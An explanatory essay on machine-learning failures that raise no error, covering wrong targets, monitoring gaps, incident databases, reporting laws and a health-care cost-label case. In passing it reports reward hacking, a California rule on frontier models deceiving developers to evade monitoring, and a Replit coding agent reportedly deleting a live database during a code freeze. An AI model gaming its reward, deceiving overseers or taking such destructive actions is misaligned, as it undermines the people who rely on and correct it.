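# Machine-learning failures that raise no error and leave no incident record

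## What a silent wrong-level failure is

A machine-learning system is software that takes part of its behaviour from data instead of from rules that engineers write. Engineers collect examples, choose a quantity for the system to predict or maximise (the target), and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. Ordinary software around the model fetches and cleans the data, runs the training, scores the result and passes predictions to people or other programs. Engineers call the whole chain a pipeline.

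A silent failure produces no exception (a program's signal that it has met a condition it cannot handle), alert or failing test. Pipelines can also fail the way other software does, as when a server runs out of memory or a file fails to arrive, but then the program stops with an exception and somebody gets an alert. Some silent failures come from the instructions themselves. People told the system to optimise or measure the wrong quantity, and every component did as instructed. "Wrong-level failure" is a descriptive label for this case, not an established term. The pipeline's own checks compare the system with its instructions, so they miss a fault one level higher, in the instructions.

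### What people watch at each stage

A pipeline begins with the choice of target, before anyone writes code. What people care about, such as a patient's need for care, is called the construct. It usually can't be recorded directly, so the team chooses a recorded quantity, called a proxy, as the target. Normally nothing monitors this stage, which produces a decision, perhaps written as a line in a planning document.

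From there on, teams have monitors, which are signals that someone watches for trouble. Engineers check that data columns have the declared names and types, that values are present and that tables are fresh. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. The practitioners described counting missing values, tracking minimum and maximum values and looking for tables that had not refreshed. Faulty data was the dominant cause of trouble in six of the seven groups.

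During training, people watch the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the target and that training tries to reduce. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and receives a score called the reward, they watch the reward too. The team then evaluates the model by running it on examples kept out of training, and a grader (a test, a program, another model or a person) decides whether each output counts as correct. The resulting score is the monitor at this stage.

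Once the system is in use, teams usually monitor response time, request volume, error rate and the spread of the model's predictions. Six of the seven focus groups tracked that spread. Accuracy is harder to measure because, as Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) note in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, the true answers often arrive late or for only a few predictions, so teams cannot compute it as they go. Four of the groups that Leest and colleagues interviewed tracked outcomes such as customer satisfaction or prevented losses, but found it hard to attribute changes in them to the model because everything else in the business was changing too. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) had alerts on their models' decisions, including one that fired when the system automatically approved fewer claims than usual, but they still held that automated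 monitoring alone could not establish whether a running system was correct.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and sorted what they monitor into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, the multi-step behaviour of agents, the serving machinery, and the application with its business results. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. Business impact received much less attention than operational performance or changes in the inputs. These findings are weak evidence about what companies do in private, because the review counts only published material and 39 of the 94 sources are websites for tools. All five layers also start after somebody has set the target, partly because the review is about systems in production. A wrong target could therefore show up only in the last layer.

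### Why a wrong target breaks no rule

A program raises an error only when something breaks a rule that somebody has stated. Dividing by zero breaks a rule built into the programming language, and text in a numeric column breaks the column's declared format. A customer age of 200 raises an error only if an engineer wrote a rule against it, as some practitioners in the focus groups had done by requiring ages between 0 and 120. Without such a rule, the program processes 200 like any other age.

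These rules don't catch a wrong target, because it is a real column with the right type and plausible values, and the training procedure fits it as readily as it would fit the right one. The program would raise an error only if someone added a rule that the target must match what the team wants. Checking that rule requires a record of what the team wants, and the team chose a proxy because it had no such record. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues about mistakes in configuring decision rules that were a valid change "from technical point of view". The system continued to behave normally but took the wrong action.

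In a made-up example, a company's support staff want to predict which tickets will end with the customer's problem solved, so that they can pass the others to senior colleagues. Their database has no field for "solved", but it records when an agent closed each ticket, so the team trains a model to predict whether an agent will close a ticket within a day. Of 1,000 tickets, agents close 900 within a day. They have solved the problem in 600 of those, and in none of the 100 that stay open. The model predicts closure correctly for 950 tickets, an accuracy of 95%.

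Of the 900 closed tickets, 300 are unsolved, yet every monitor is normal. No columns have missing values, the loss fell smoothly, the score on held-out tickets matches the score in use, responses are quick, and the share of tickets that the model predicts will close is the same as last month.

The team wanted to predict whether tickets were solved, and the model does this with an accuracy between 65% and 75%. Closure and solution disagree on 300 tickets, and the predictions disagree with closure on 50, so the predictions disagree with solution on between 250 and 350. A model that predicted closure perfectly would score 70%, so the team could work for a year on the last five points of closure accuracy and end up about where it started. More testing would not help either, because the held-out tickets carry the same closure label as the training tickets. A larger test set would give a more precise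 estimate of the 95% but no information about the 300 tickets on which closure and solution disagree.

### A formal definition

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, a preprint by an independent researcher who also assembled a set of public incidents, gives this situation a formal definition. Let s be the state of a system, and let M be the set of monitors that the team has deployed. Each monitor Mᵢ has a healthy reference, the readings it gives when the system is not failing. She then defines a detectability function:

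δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one monitor Mᵢ in M gives a reading Mᵢ(s) outside its healthy reference, and δ(s, M) = 0 otherwise.

Bajaj calls a failing system "evaluation-blind" when δ(s, M) = 0, meaning that every deployed monitor reads as it would in a healthy system. Her first formal definition is stricter and requires that no auxiliary signal at all would expose the failure. The δ version counts only the deployed monitors, which matches her informal wording and is more useful. As a real example, she cites Pandey's study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

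The weakest part of this definition is the healthy reference, because it requires someone to have observed the system, or one like it, while it was working. The ticket model has predicted the wrong thing since its first day, so its "normal" readings come from a failing system. A monitor that compares this month with last month is comparing two months of failure.

Bajaj next distinguishes two kinds of blindness by what the team could have measured. M* denotes every measurement that the available signals would allow, deployed or not. Blindness is incidental if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1, meaning that a monitor could catch the failure but nobody has installed it. Blindness is structural if δ(s, M*) = 0, meaning that no function of the available signals can tell the failing system from a healthy one, so the team needs a new source of information to detect the failure.

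The ticket failure is incidental if customers can still be reached. Someone could pick ten closed tickets at random and ask the customers whether their problems were solved. If a third of all closed tickets are unsolved, the chance that all ten were solved is (2/3)¹⁰, under 2%.

Structural blindness does occur, as an example from the focus groups shows. When a hospital intervenes early with a patient whom a model has flagged as at risk, nobody can observe whether that patient would have returned to the hospital without the intervention. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues avoided this problem by making predictions for a portion of its traffic and deliberately not acting on them. Other teams could not do this, because regulation prohibited it or a missed case would have cost too much. What counts as "available" therefore depends on law and money as well as on instruments, and a failure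 can move from one category to the other when a rule changes.

Bajaj's leading example of structural blindness does not hold up. It concerns GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models, as implemented in Hugging Face's open-source library TRL. The training formula penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, and correcting this penalty requires a separate probability ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word). By Bajaj's account, under one setting the code gave every token the average ratio for the whole sequence. In a three-token sequence with ratios of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, each token would get 1.5. The result is an ordinary number, so nothing crashed, and she reports that the loss, reward and benchmark scores all looked healthy. A contributor found the fault by comparing the code with a published specification. She calls the failure structural because, in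 her view, no measurement during training could have exposed it without that comparison.

But her table of four training cases lists two ways to detect the formula error: comparing the code with the specification, or auditing the per-token ratios. The audit needs only the intended formula and probabilities that the run already computes. By her own definition, then, δ(s, M*) = 1 and the blindness is incidental. She could reply that the formula comes from outside the system and so is not one of its signals. But that objection would rule out nearly every check, including her own example of a merely missing monitor, a pattern search for personal data in outputs, because somebody has to know from outside what personal data looks like. The label matters because a team that believes a formula error is structurally invisible has no reason to write the test that would catch it.

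The title that Bajaj's reference list gives for the repair describes the opposite substitution, from per-token to average. Her claim that any run with the sequence-level setting had corrupted gradients is too strong, because Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a recipe for that setting in which the penalty has zero weight, so a mistake in the penalty would not change the gradients. Neither point affects the argument about classification, which depends only on the kind of error.

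### Crashes, ordinary inaccuracy and drift

Crashes are the easy contrast. When a serving machine exhausts its memory, requests fail and the error rate jumps within seconds.

Ordinary inaccuracy also differs from a silent wrong-level failure, although neither raises an alert. The ticket model misjudges closure 50 times in 1,000. The team knows that number and can decide whether to accept it or try to lower it with more data or a better model. No one computes a figure that shows the 300 unsolved tickets.

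People most easily confuse a wrong target with drift, which is a change in the world or the data after training. Shankar and Parameswaran reduce the many varieties of drift to two, and illustrate them with a model that predicts whether a taxi passenger will tip more than 20%. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but P(Y|X), the probability of a given result Y for given inputs X, stays the same. For example, more rides start near Times Square on New Year's Eve, but the same sort of ride earns the same sort of tip. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, as when the same passengers tip less in a recession.

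Both definitions take Y as given. Let Z be the construct that Y is meant to measure. In the support team's case, Y is closure and Z is solution. A wrong-level failure is a gap between Y and Z, and it can persist for years while P(X) and P(Y|X) stay constant. Drift can also be silent, since accuracy may be unavailable and, as Shankar and Parameswaran note, performance can fall while every assertion in the code passes. But drift changes P(X) or P(Y|X), so a comparison with older data may reveal it.

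Wrong-level failures can overlap with drift. Suppose the company begins to close tickets automatically when a customer has been quiet for 20 hours, and agents had already been closing most of those tickets within the day. The closure rate barely changes, but the link between closure and solution weakens, so a proxy that may once have been decent gets worse. This is drift in the ordinary sense, but monitors on X and Y will not detect it because nobody records that link.

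### Wrong specification and wrong execution

The ticket model and the GRPO bug are both silent failures that leave a system optimising something nobody wanted, but the mistake entered at different points. People wrote the wrong specification for the ticket model, and the software implemented it correctly. In Bajaj's account of GRPO, the specification was right, but the code departed from it without causing an error. Because the machine follows the code regardless of the specification, it had the wrong instructions in both cases.

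The two failures need different checks. A reviewer can find a wrong execution by comparing the code with the specification. The ticket model's code matches its specification, so the same reviewer will approve it. A reviewer can find a wrong specification only with evidence from outside it, such as customers' replies or the judgement of someone who does the work. Designers of health-care models face this problem when they pick a recorded label to stand for illness. Reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the program that evaluates it, is also a specification failure. Bajaj cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the model did what its objective specified, but past a certain amount of optimisation, its score kept rising while quality as people judged it fell.

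Wrong execution often has a more mundane source than a formula in a training library. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues in an interview about a join and some filters in the data preparation. After a few months, the team noticed that one filter had excluded a quarter of the data. Filters are meant to remove rows, and no rule limited how many this one could remove.

The two are often hard to tell apart because nobody has settled and written down the intent, so nobody can say whether the code has departed from it. In five of the seven focus groups, the standard of correctness was at least partly in people's heads, and one practitioner said "our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Some groups also disagreed about the standard itself. Data scientists called a model correct if its predictions matched the true rate in the population, while business staff called it correct if it triggered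 about as many actions as they wanted.

### Older names for the problem

Statisticians described the wrong-specification case long before machine learning was an industry. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) added a third error, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", to the two standard errors of hypothesis testing, the false alarm and the miss. Other statisticians have used "error of the third kind" for other mistakes. Most of Kimball's examples came from his own consulting, and two of them show how much depends on luck.

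In one case Kimball describes, an engineer brought a list of 19 particle sizes to a busy statistician and explained that his method could not detect anything smaller than 0.7. The statistician handed him a paper on estimating distributions with a missing tail. The numbers were actually cut-off diameters fixed by the procedure, not a sample of particles, and the real measurements were the percentages of particles above each diameter. The mistake surfaced only because a figure the engineer computed fell far outside a table in the paper, which had accidentally served as a range check. Kimball remarks that the error could otherwise have gone unnoticed indefinitely.

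In the other, a geneticist compared the effects of gamma rays and neutrons on mutation. About 7% of the neutron dose was gamma radiation, so he subtracted 7% from the dose and gave the "corrected" figures to a statistician. But the mutations caused by that gamma radiation remained in the data. The regressions and significance test produced results, and no number was out of range. Someone would have had to ask what "corrected" meant to find the problem.

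Kimball blamed poor communication between the person with the problem and the person with the method. A later paper, *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, adds a less innocent cause: many statisticians replace the researcher's question with one that is mathematically tractable. Teams that train models have the same temptation, since they record when a task is closed but not when the problem is solved.

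The statistician George Box spoke of a big approximation and a small one. An article in the magazine Significance explains the big one as the step from the real question to the statistical question, and the small one is made in solving the statistical question. For the ticket model, the small approximation is wrong on 5% of tickets and the big one on 30%. John Tukey went further and preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. The statistician David Hand has never been entirely convinced by these sayings, and the ticket case partly supports his doubt. A proxy is a fault only when it differs from the real target enough to matter for the use. If agents had solved 890 of the 900 closed tickets, the model would have been at least 94% accurate on "solved", and predicting closure would have been a sensible choice.

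Kimball's term does not cover wrong execution, where the question is right and the answer is wrong. Neither does construct validity, the nearest idea in psychology, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes it from validation against a criterion, in which an investigator who wants to predict some outcome gives people a test, measures the outcome separately and computes the correlation. Accuracy on a label is validation against a criterion. That is enough if the label is the thing of interest, and the support team mistakenly treated closure as if it were. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies construct validity to tests of language models, divides it into narrower questions. Closure has face validity because it looks like a reasonable sign of a solved problem. The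 team never examined its convergent validity, which is whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as a customer survey.

Goodhart's law describes a process, though it is often mentioned alongside these failures. In its original form, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Steele (1999) stresses in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity is real at first and depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The 300 unsolved tickets existed before the company used the model for anything, so no such pressure caused them. If managers began paying agents per ticket closed, agents would have a reason to close more tickets unsolved, and Goodhart's law would widen the existing gap between closed and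 solved tickets.

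## Why incident records miss these failures

A team that suspects a wrong target might look for earlier cases in companies' outage logs, in collections of AI failure news kept by volunteers and international bodies, or in the reports that regulators receive by law. Few silent wrong-level failures appear in any of these. An incident ledger, meaning any organised record of failures, contains only what somebody noticed, recognised as a failure of the system and wrote down. A failure that raises no alert can be missed at any of those steps.

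### Inside the company

Companies usually record a failure in a post-mortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what engineers changed afterwards. Engineers don't write one for every fault. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) lists common triggers: downtime that users can see, lost data, intervention by an on-call engineer, a slow repair, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand. The support team's ticket model, which predicts closed tickets instead of solved ones, would meet none of the first four. It could meet the fifth, but only after someone discovered that many closed tickets were unsolved. By then the easiest course is to change the label and retrain the model without writing a post-mortem.

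The best-known study of such a log is *How ML Breaks*, a 2020 conference talk by Google engineers Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood. It covers a decade of outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They examined 96 outages and attributed about 60 to causes not specific to machine learning. Many of those came from the difficulty of running one job across many machines.

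An incident log is good evidence about outages and useful to a team trying to keep its pipeline running, but it is poor evidence about how machine-learning systems fail in general. If a pipeline trains smoothly on the wrong quantity for a month, this causes no outage and so leaves no entry. The log records nearly every crash but almost no wrong training targets, so the proportions of failures in it depend heavily on what qualified for entry.

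*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That is a large gap in monitoring, but this figure too covers only incidents that somebody eventually reported. Some of them probably did raise an error, since a customer can see an error message before an alert fires.

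Researchers can learn about failures that no log contains by interviewing practitioners. For *"Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked on high-stakes uses such as health care. Of them, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem in the data causes compounding problems downstream, and 45% had experienced at least two. The teams had no clear indicator that a cascade was under way and often discovered it late. The study predates today's language models, and its percentages count people who remembered a cascade, so they do not measure how often cascades occur per project.

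More recent interviews suggest that the problem persists. The filter that removed a quarter of one team's data became public because a practitioner mentioned it to Leest and colleagues. Unwritten standards of correctness also make it harder to write a post-mortem once a failure is discovered, because the writer has to say what the system should have done.

### Six filters before a public record

A failure has to pass through more steps to reach a public database than to reach a company's own log. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The ticket model illustrates each filter.

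A failure enters an incident record only if someone detects it, recognises the harm as a failure of the AI system, and records it. Each customer with an unsolved problem knows about one ticket, but nobody adds them up. An annoyed customer will probably blame the support agent. The company's own database makes the failure harder to discover because it lists the 300 unsolved tickets as closed.

The fourth filter is disclosure, which requires the record to reach a person who reports it. Some developers publish post-mortems of silent failures, but a company that finds a bad label in an internal tool has little reason to publish one. The report then has to enter a database, which usually requires press coverage. Finally, the report has to fall within the database's scope, and three hundred unanswered support requests may not count as harm.

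Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate how many failures pass each filter. The rates in the following table are invented, only to show how the filters combine. Each rate is the share of failures that pass a filter after passing all the earlier ones. The loud failure could be a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian, and the silent failure could be a model with the wrong target.

| Filter | What has to happen | Loud failure (invented rate) | Silent failure (invented rate) |
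|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attribution | Somebody connects it with the AI system | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **All six** | **Product of the rates** | **0.194** | **0.000225** |

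The database would record about 1,900 of every 10,000 loud failures, but only about 2 of every 10,000 silent ones. If the two kinds were equally common, it would contain 864 loud failures for each silent one. Every rate in the last column is at least one in ten, so this result does not depend on an extreme assumption about any one step. Improving only one step would still leave most silent failures unrecorded. For example, raising their detection rate from 0.1 to 0.9 would increase the number recorded from about 2 to about 20 in 10,000.

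*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 publicly recorded AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in those filings, even though the incidents were already public. However, securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company may have acknowledged an incident elsewhere.

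Allmendinger and colleagues also ran a much weaker test, checking whether a filing mentioned the general kind of risk involved. Filings did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. The study does not separate silent incidents from loud ones. Still, like these societal harms, the harm from a wrong target tends to be spread thinly over many people, so no single victim has much of a claim to press.

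### What the databases count as an incident

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database listed 1,460 incidents, and the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, its term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, and most contributors who described their methods submit incidents they happen to read about. Human editors then decide what to include. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It processes articles in a rolling four-day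 window, so it may record a follow-up article published a month later as a new event.

The definitions that incident databases use matter at least as much as their sources. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Near harm" includes self-driving cars that ran red lights without hitting anyone. The OECD counts an event only if an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a third collection, AIAAIC, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that "becomes public".

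A wrong metric is hard to fit into any of these. Suppose a company compares two coding models on a benchmark whose tests reject some correct solutions, and buys the weaker model as a result. For a year its programmers get slightly worse suggestions. Nobody is injured, no property is damaged, and no single day stands out as the date of an incident. The benchmark was wrong before the purchase and would have been wrong without it. Even if the company reported all of this, a record of harm events would have no obvious place for it.

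The AI Incident Database comes closer to covering these failures with a separate category for "issues", which are alleged harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). A faulty medical benchmark could qualify as an issue, but somebody still has to find the fault and allege the harm, so the category widens only the last of the six filters.

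Paeth and colleagues also discuss harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Their editors accept such cases but admit that they are among the hardest to analyse and compare. The database includes the long-running Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, so the case has no definite starting date. It became famous after many children had gone into foster care and the government had resigned. Few wrong targets will have consequences on that scale, so most will stay out of the database.

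Specialised registries can be more careful about evidence and still leave out the relevant cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a browser or a programming environment. Kumar and colleagues merged duplicates among 602 candidate reports, which left 487 records. Each record needs a source that can still be retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. They set aside 52 leads that lacked such support.

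The registry excludes audits of bias in model outputs. It also excludes non-generative classifiers that rank people or decide who is eligible for something, such as a model that ranks patients by the wrong measure of need. Kumar and colleagues, who disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, warn that the registry cannot support claims about automated discrimination in general. The registry does contain 92 "safety failures", meaning events that no attacker triggered, and 87 of them had real consequences. But many failures without an attacker are easy to notice. In one record, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze.

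### A dataset that labels silence

The large databases do not record whether an alert fired, so the share of silent failures in them is unknown. Bajaj, whose definition of evaluation blindness is in the previous section, built a small dataset that records this. It contains 36 incidents from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers and the press, plus 14 composites that she constructed from anonymised company failures and excluded from her claims about frequency. She called an incident silent if no monitoring alert fired and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

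By this standard, 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) were silent, including all five evaluation failures but none of the four infrastructure failures. The evaluation failures went undetected for a median of 30 days.

Bajaj defines evaluation failures as failures of the measurement system that should have caught other failures, and she says this class is blind by definition. All five were therefore silent by definition, which makes the result much weaker than it looks. Of the other 31 incidents, 14 (45%) were silent, which is still a lot. The 720-hour figure can include only failures that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay among all evaluation failures must be longer, and some have still not been found.

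Another problem is that Bajaj assigned the labels herself. A second engineer, given definitions of the six failure classes and descriptions of the incidents, labelled 20 of them and agreed with her on every one. However, he labelled only the class of failure, so his agreement doesn't confirm which incidents were silent. Bajaj also discloses that she cites a paper he wrote.

At least one case, the Post Office's Horizon system, does not belong in a study of AI because Horizon was conventional accounting software. It reported false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 British sub-postmasters, a terrible example of people trusting a system's output over other evidence.

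Some of the severity figures in Bajaj's table cannot be right as labelled. The table lists 71% of the four public infrastructure incidents as critical or high in severity, but no whole number of incidents out of four gives 71%. The figures of 67% for four model-drift incidents and 85% for ten integration incidents are impossible for the same reason. All three percentages fit if the composite cases are included (5 of 7, 4 of 6 and 11 of 13), so the column probably mixes public and composite cases. The percentages for silence do fit the public counts, and the incidents they represent add up to 19, so this mistake doesn't affect the headline figure.

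Even with perfect labels, the 53% would describe only the cases Bajaj collected. If the invented pass rates were correct, a record with 19 silent failures and 17 others would imply nearly a thousand silent failures for every loud one. That is possible, but the silent failures in her dataset seem more likely to have been unusual ones that passed the filters much more easily because they ended in court or in a published paper. Her sixth class, operational failures such as a missing alert or missing instructions for responding, has no public cases, and all six examples are composites. She also thinks evaluation failures are substantially undercounted, because no court document records that an evaluation pipeline missed a contaminated benchmark.

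### Reports that the law requires

A legal duty to report could in principle reveal failures that organizations would otherwise not disclose. The longest experience with such a duty comes from medical devices. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports in the MAUDE database. The rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A model that accurately predicts the wrong quantity meets its specifications. It arguably does not perform "as intended", but somebody would first have to notice that the quantity is wrong.

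*More than Algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 reports to MAUDE, from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, and 16% involved actual harm. We would expect roughly this pattern if people report the problems they can see. A radiographer can tell that a scan is unusable, but a doctor who receives a plausible risk score cannot easily tell that the developers trained the model on a poor label. The reports therefore don't show whether such labels are rare or only hard to see. Babic and colleagues (2025) reviewed the adverse-event reports for AI devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing whether these devices are safe and effective.

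AI-specific laws are newer and mostly narrower. The table shows their status in October 2026, with the triggers as Sidhu and colleagues describe them.

| Duty | In force? | What triggers a report | Would it cover a silent wrong target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not yet | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, if it leads to one of these and the provider finds out |
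| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, since August 2025 | The same "serious incident" | As above, but only for the most capable models |
| California, developers of frontier models | Yes, since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | Almost never |
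| New York, developers of frontier models | From January 2027 | The same as California | Almost never |

The first row matters most for ordinary machine learning, because high-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, so in practice it will presumably be delayed too.

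The clause on fundamental rights could cover some silent failures once it applies. A hiring model that discriminates because its developers chose a bad target might breach those obligations without any crash or injury. But the reporting deadlines, which run from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, begin only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. The reports go to authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nothing obliges those authorities to combine or publish them, so a team looking for precedents may not benefit.

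California's law requires a report when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The requirement applies even if no harm has occurred. Such a model might well raise no alert, so the requirement can cover some silent failures, but it doesn't cover a model that openly pursues the target it was given.

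Reporting also cannot recover information that no longer exists. Paeth and colleagues expect facts to be missing even under mandatory reporting, since logs may be inadequate, lost or deliberately destroyed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and system documentation for investigators, because public reports rarely include enough information to find a cause. The investigation of a silent failure may start a year after the failure, long after the company has deleted its routine logs.

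### What a ledger can still establish

Mengesha and colleagues know about these limitations and still defend the use of incident databases. They first argue that a database sets a lower bound on harm, since the true amount cannot be smaller than the amount recorded. This holds if someone removes duplicates and false reports. The bound's usefulness depends on how close it is to the true amount, and their own case study gives some idea of how close that is.

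Researchers asked how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users seek support. A chatbot that responds badly in such a conversation raises no error. The researchers found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about the topic, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. They separately estimated, from user numbers and OpenAI's published figures on its own models' responses, that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

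The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's and have similar users. The comparison also somewhat overstates how much the ledger misses, since a conversation that goes badly is much more common than one that ends in physical harm. Even so, the gap is about six orders of magnitude, and most of it would remain even if the estimate were far off. The estimate was possible because a company measured its own system's outputs and published the results.

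The second argument is that a ledger that misses nearly all failures could still show whether failures are increasing, provided it records a constant share of them. If that share is p, and the true numbers of failures in two years are N₁ and N₂, the ledger records pN₁ and pN₂. The ratio of the second count to the first is N₂/N₁, the true rate of growth, because p cancels out.

This may work tolerably well for loud failures, but for silent ones p is tiny and probably unstable. At the invented rate, the ledger would record an average of 2.25 out of 10,000 silent failures, and 4.5 out of 20,000. With numbers this small, if each failure enters the record independently, there is about a one in four chance that the recorded number stays level or falls when the true number doubles. And if companies began to check their targets and detection rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the record would double and the systems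 would appear to be getting worse, even though the number of failures had not changed.

Kumar and colleagues found that their registry's composition shifts in this way, so the share of records with real harm changes from year to year with the mix of field reports and researchers' demonstrations. In one main group of records the share was 24%, and it rose to 40% when they removed the ten largest sources. They refuse to infer failure rates or deployment risk from such figures, and cite a precedent in aviation. NASA has run a voluntary system for aviation staff to report safety problems for decades, yet it states that the reports cannot be used to estimate either the total frequency of events or a stable trend. Mengesha and colleagues partly meet this objection, since they claim only that *stable* biases cancel under a fixed method of measurement. They also accept that some harms are too diffuse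 or private for incident reports, and recommend surveys and company data for those.

Aviation uses its reports mainly for learning, and frequency matters less there because one well-documented case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a security test for agents, and found that all 1,054 of the test's cases involved an attacker. Designers of such tests can use the 92 registry records without an attacker to see what their tests leave out. People who review models could use a ledger of wrong targets in the same way, if it had enough entries.

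Near-miss reporting is the most promising way to get records of these failures. Aviation and health care collect reports of events that almost caused harm, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. An engineer who discovers before launch that a label is wrong has had a near miss and could report it without admitting to any harm. But the engineer has to look for the error to find it, whereas a pilot who narrowly avoids another aircraft knows at once that something went wrong.

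Under the invented rates, if near-miss reporting raised the disclosure rate for silent failures from 0.1 to 0.5 and brought all of them within scope, the ledger would record about 22 in 10,000 of them instead of 2. If teams also found nine in ten of their silent failures, it would record about 200 in 10,000.

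## Checking that the target is the right one

Incident records include too few cases of wrong targets for a team to learn much about its own target, so the team has to check it directly. This is easiest before training, when changing the target takes almost no work, but a team can also check the target of a model already in use.

Measuring accuracy on the proxy cannot replace this check, because it estimates only how often the model disagrees with the proxy, not how often the proxy disagrees with the construct. If those shares are a and b, the model's error on the construct lies between |a − b| and a + b, as in the ticket model example. The same arithmetic holds for any yes-or-no target.

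### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

The most thoroughly documented case of a wrong target comes from American health care. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital.

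The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but the label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

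The algorithm predicted spending well. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and tested whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome in both groups. When the outcome was cost, the averages were nearly the same. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

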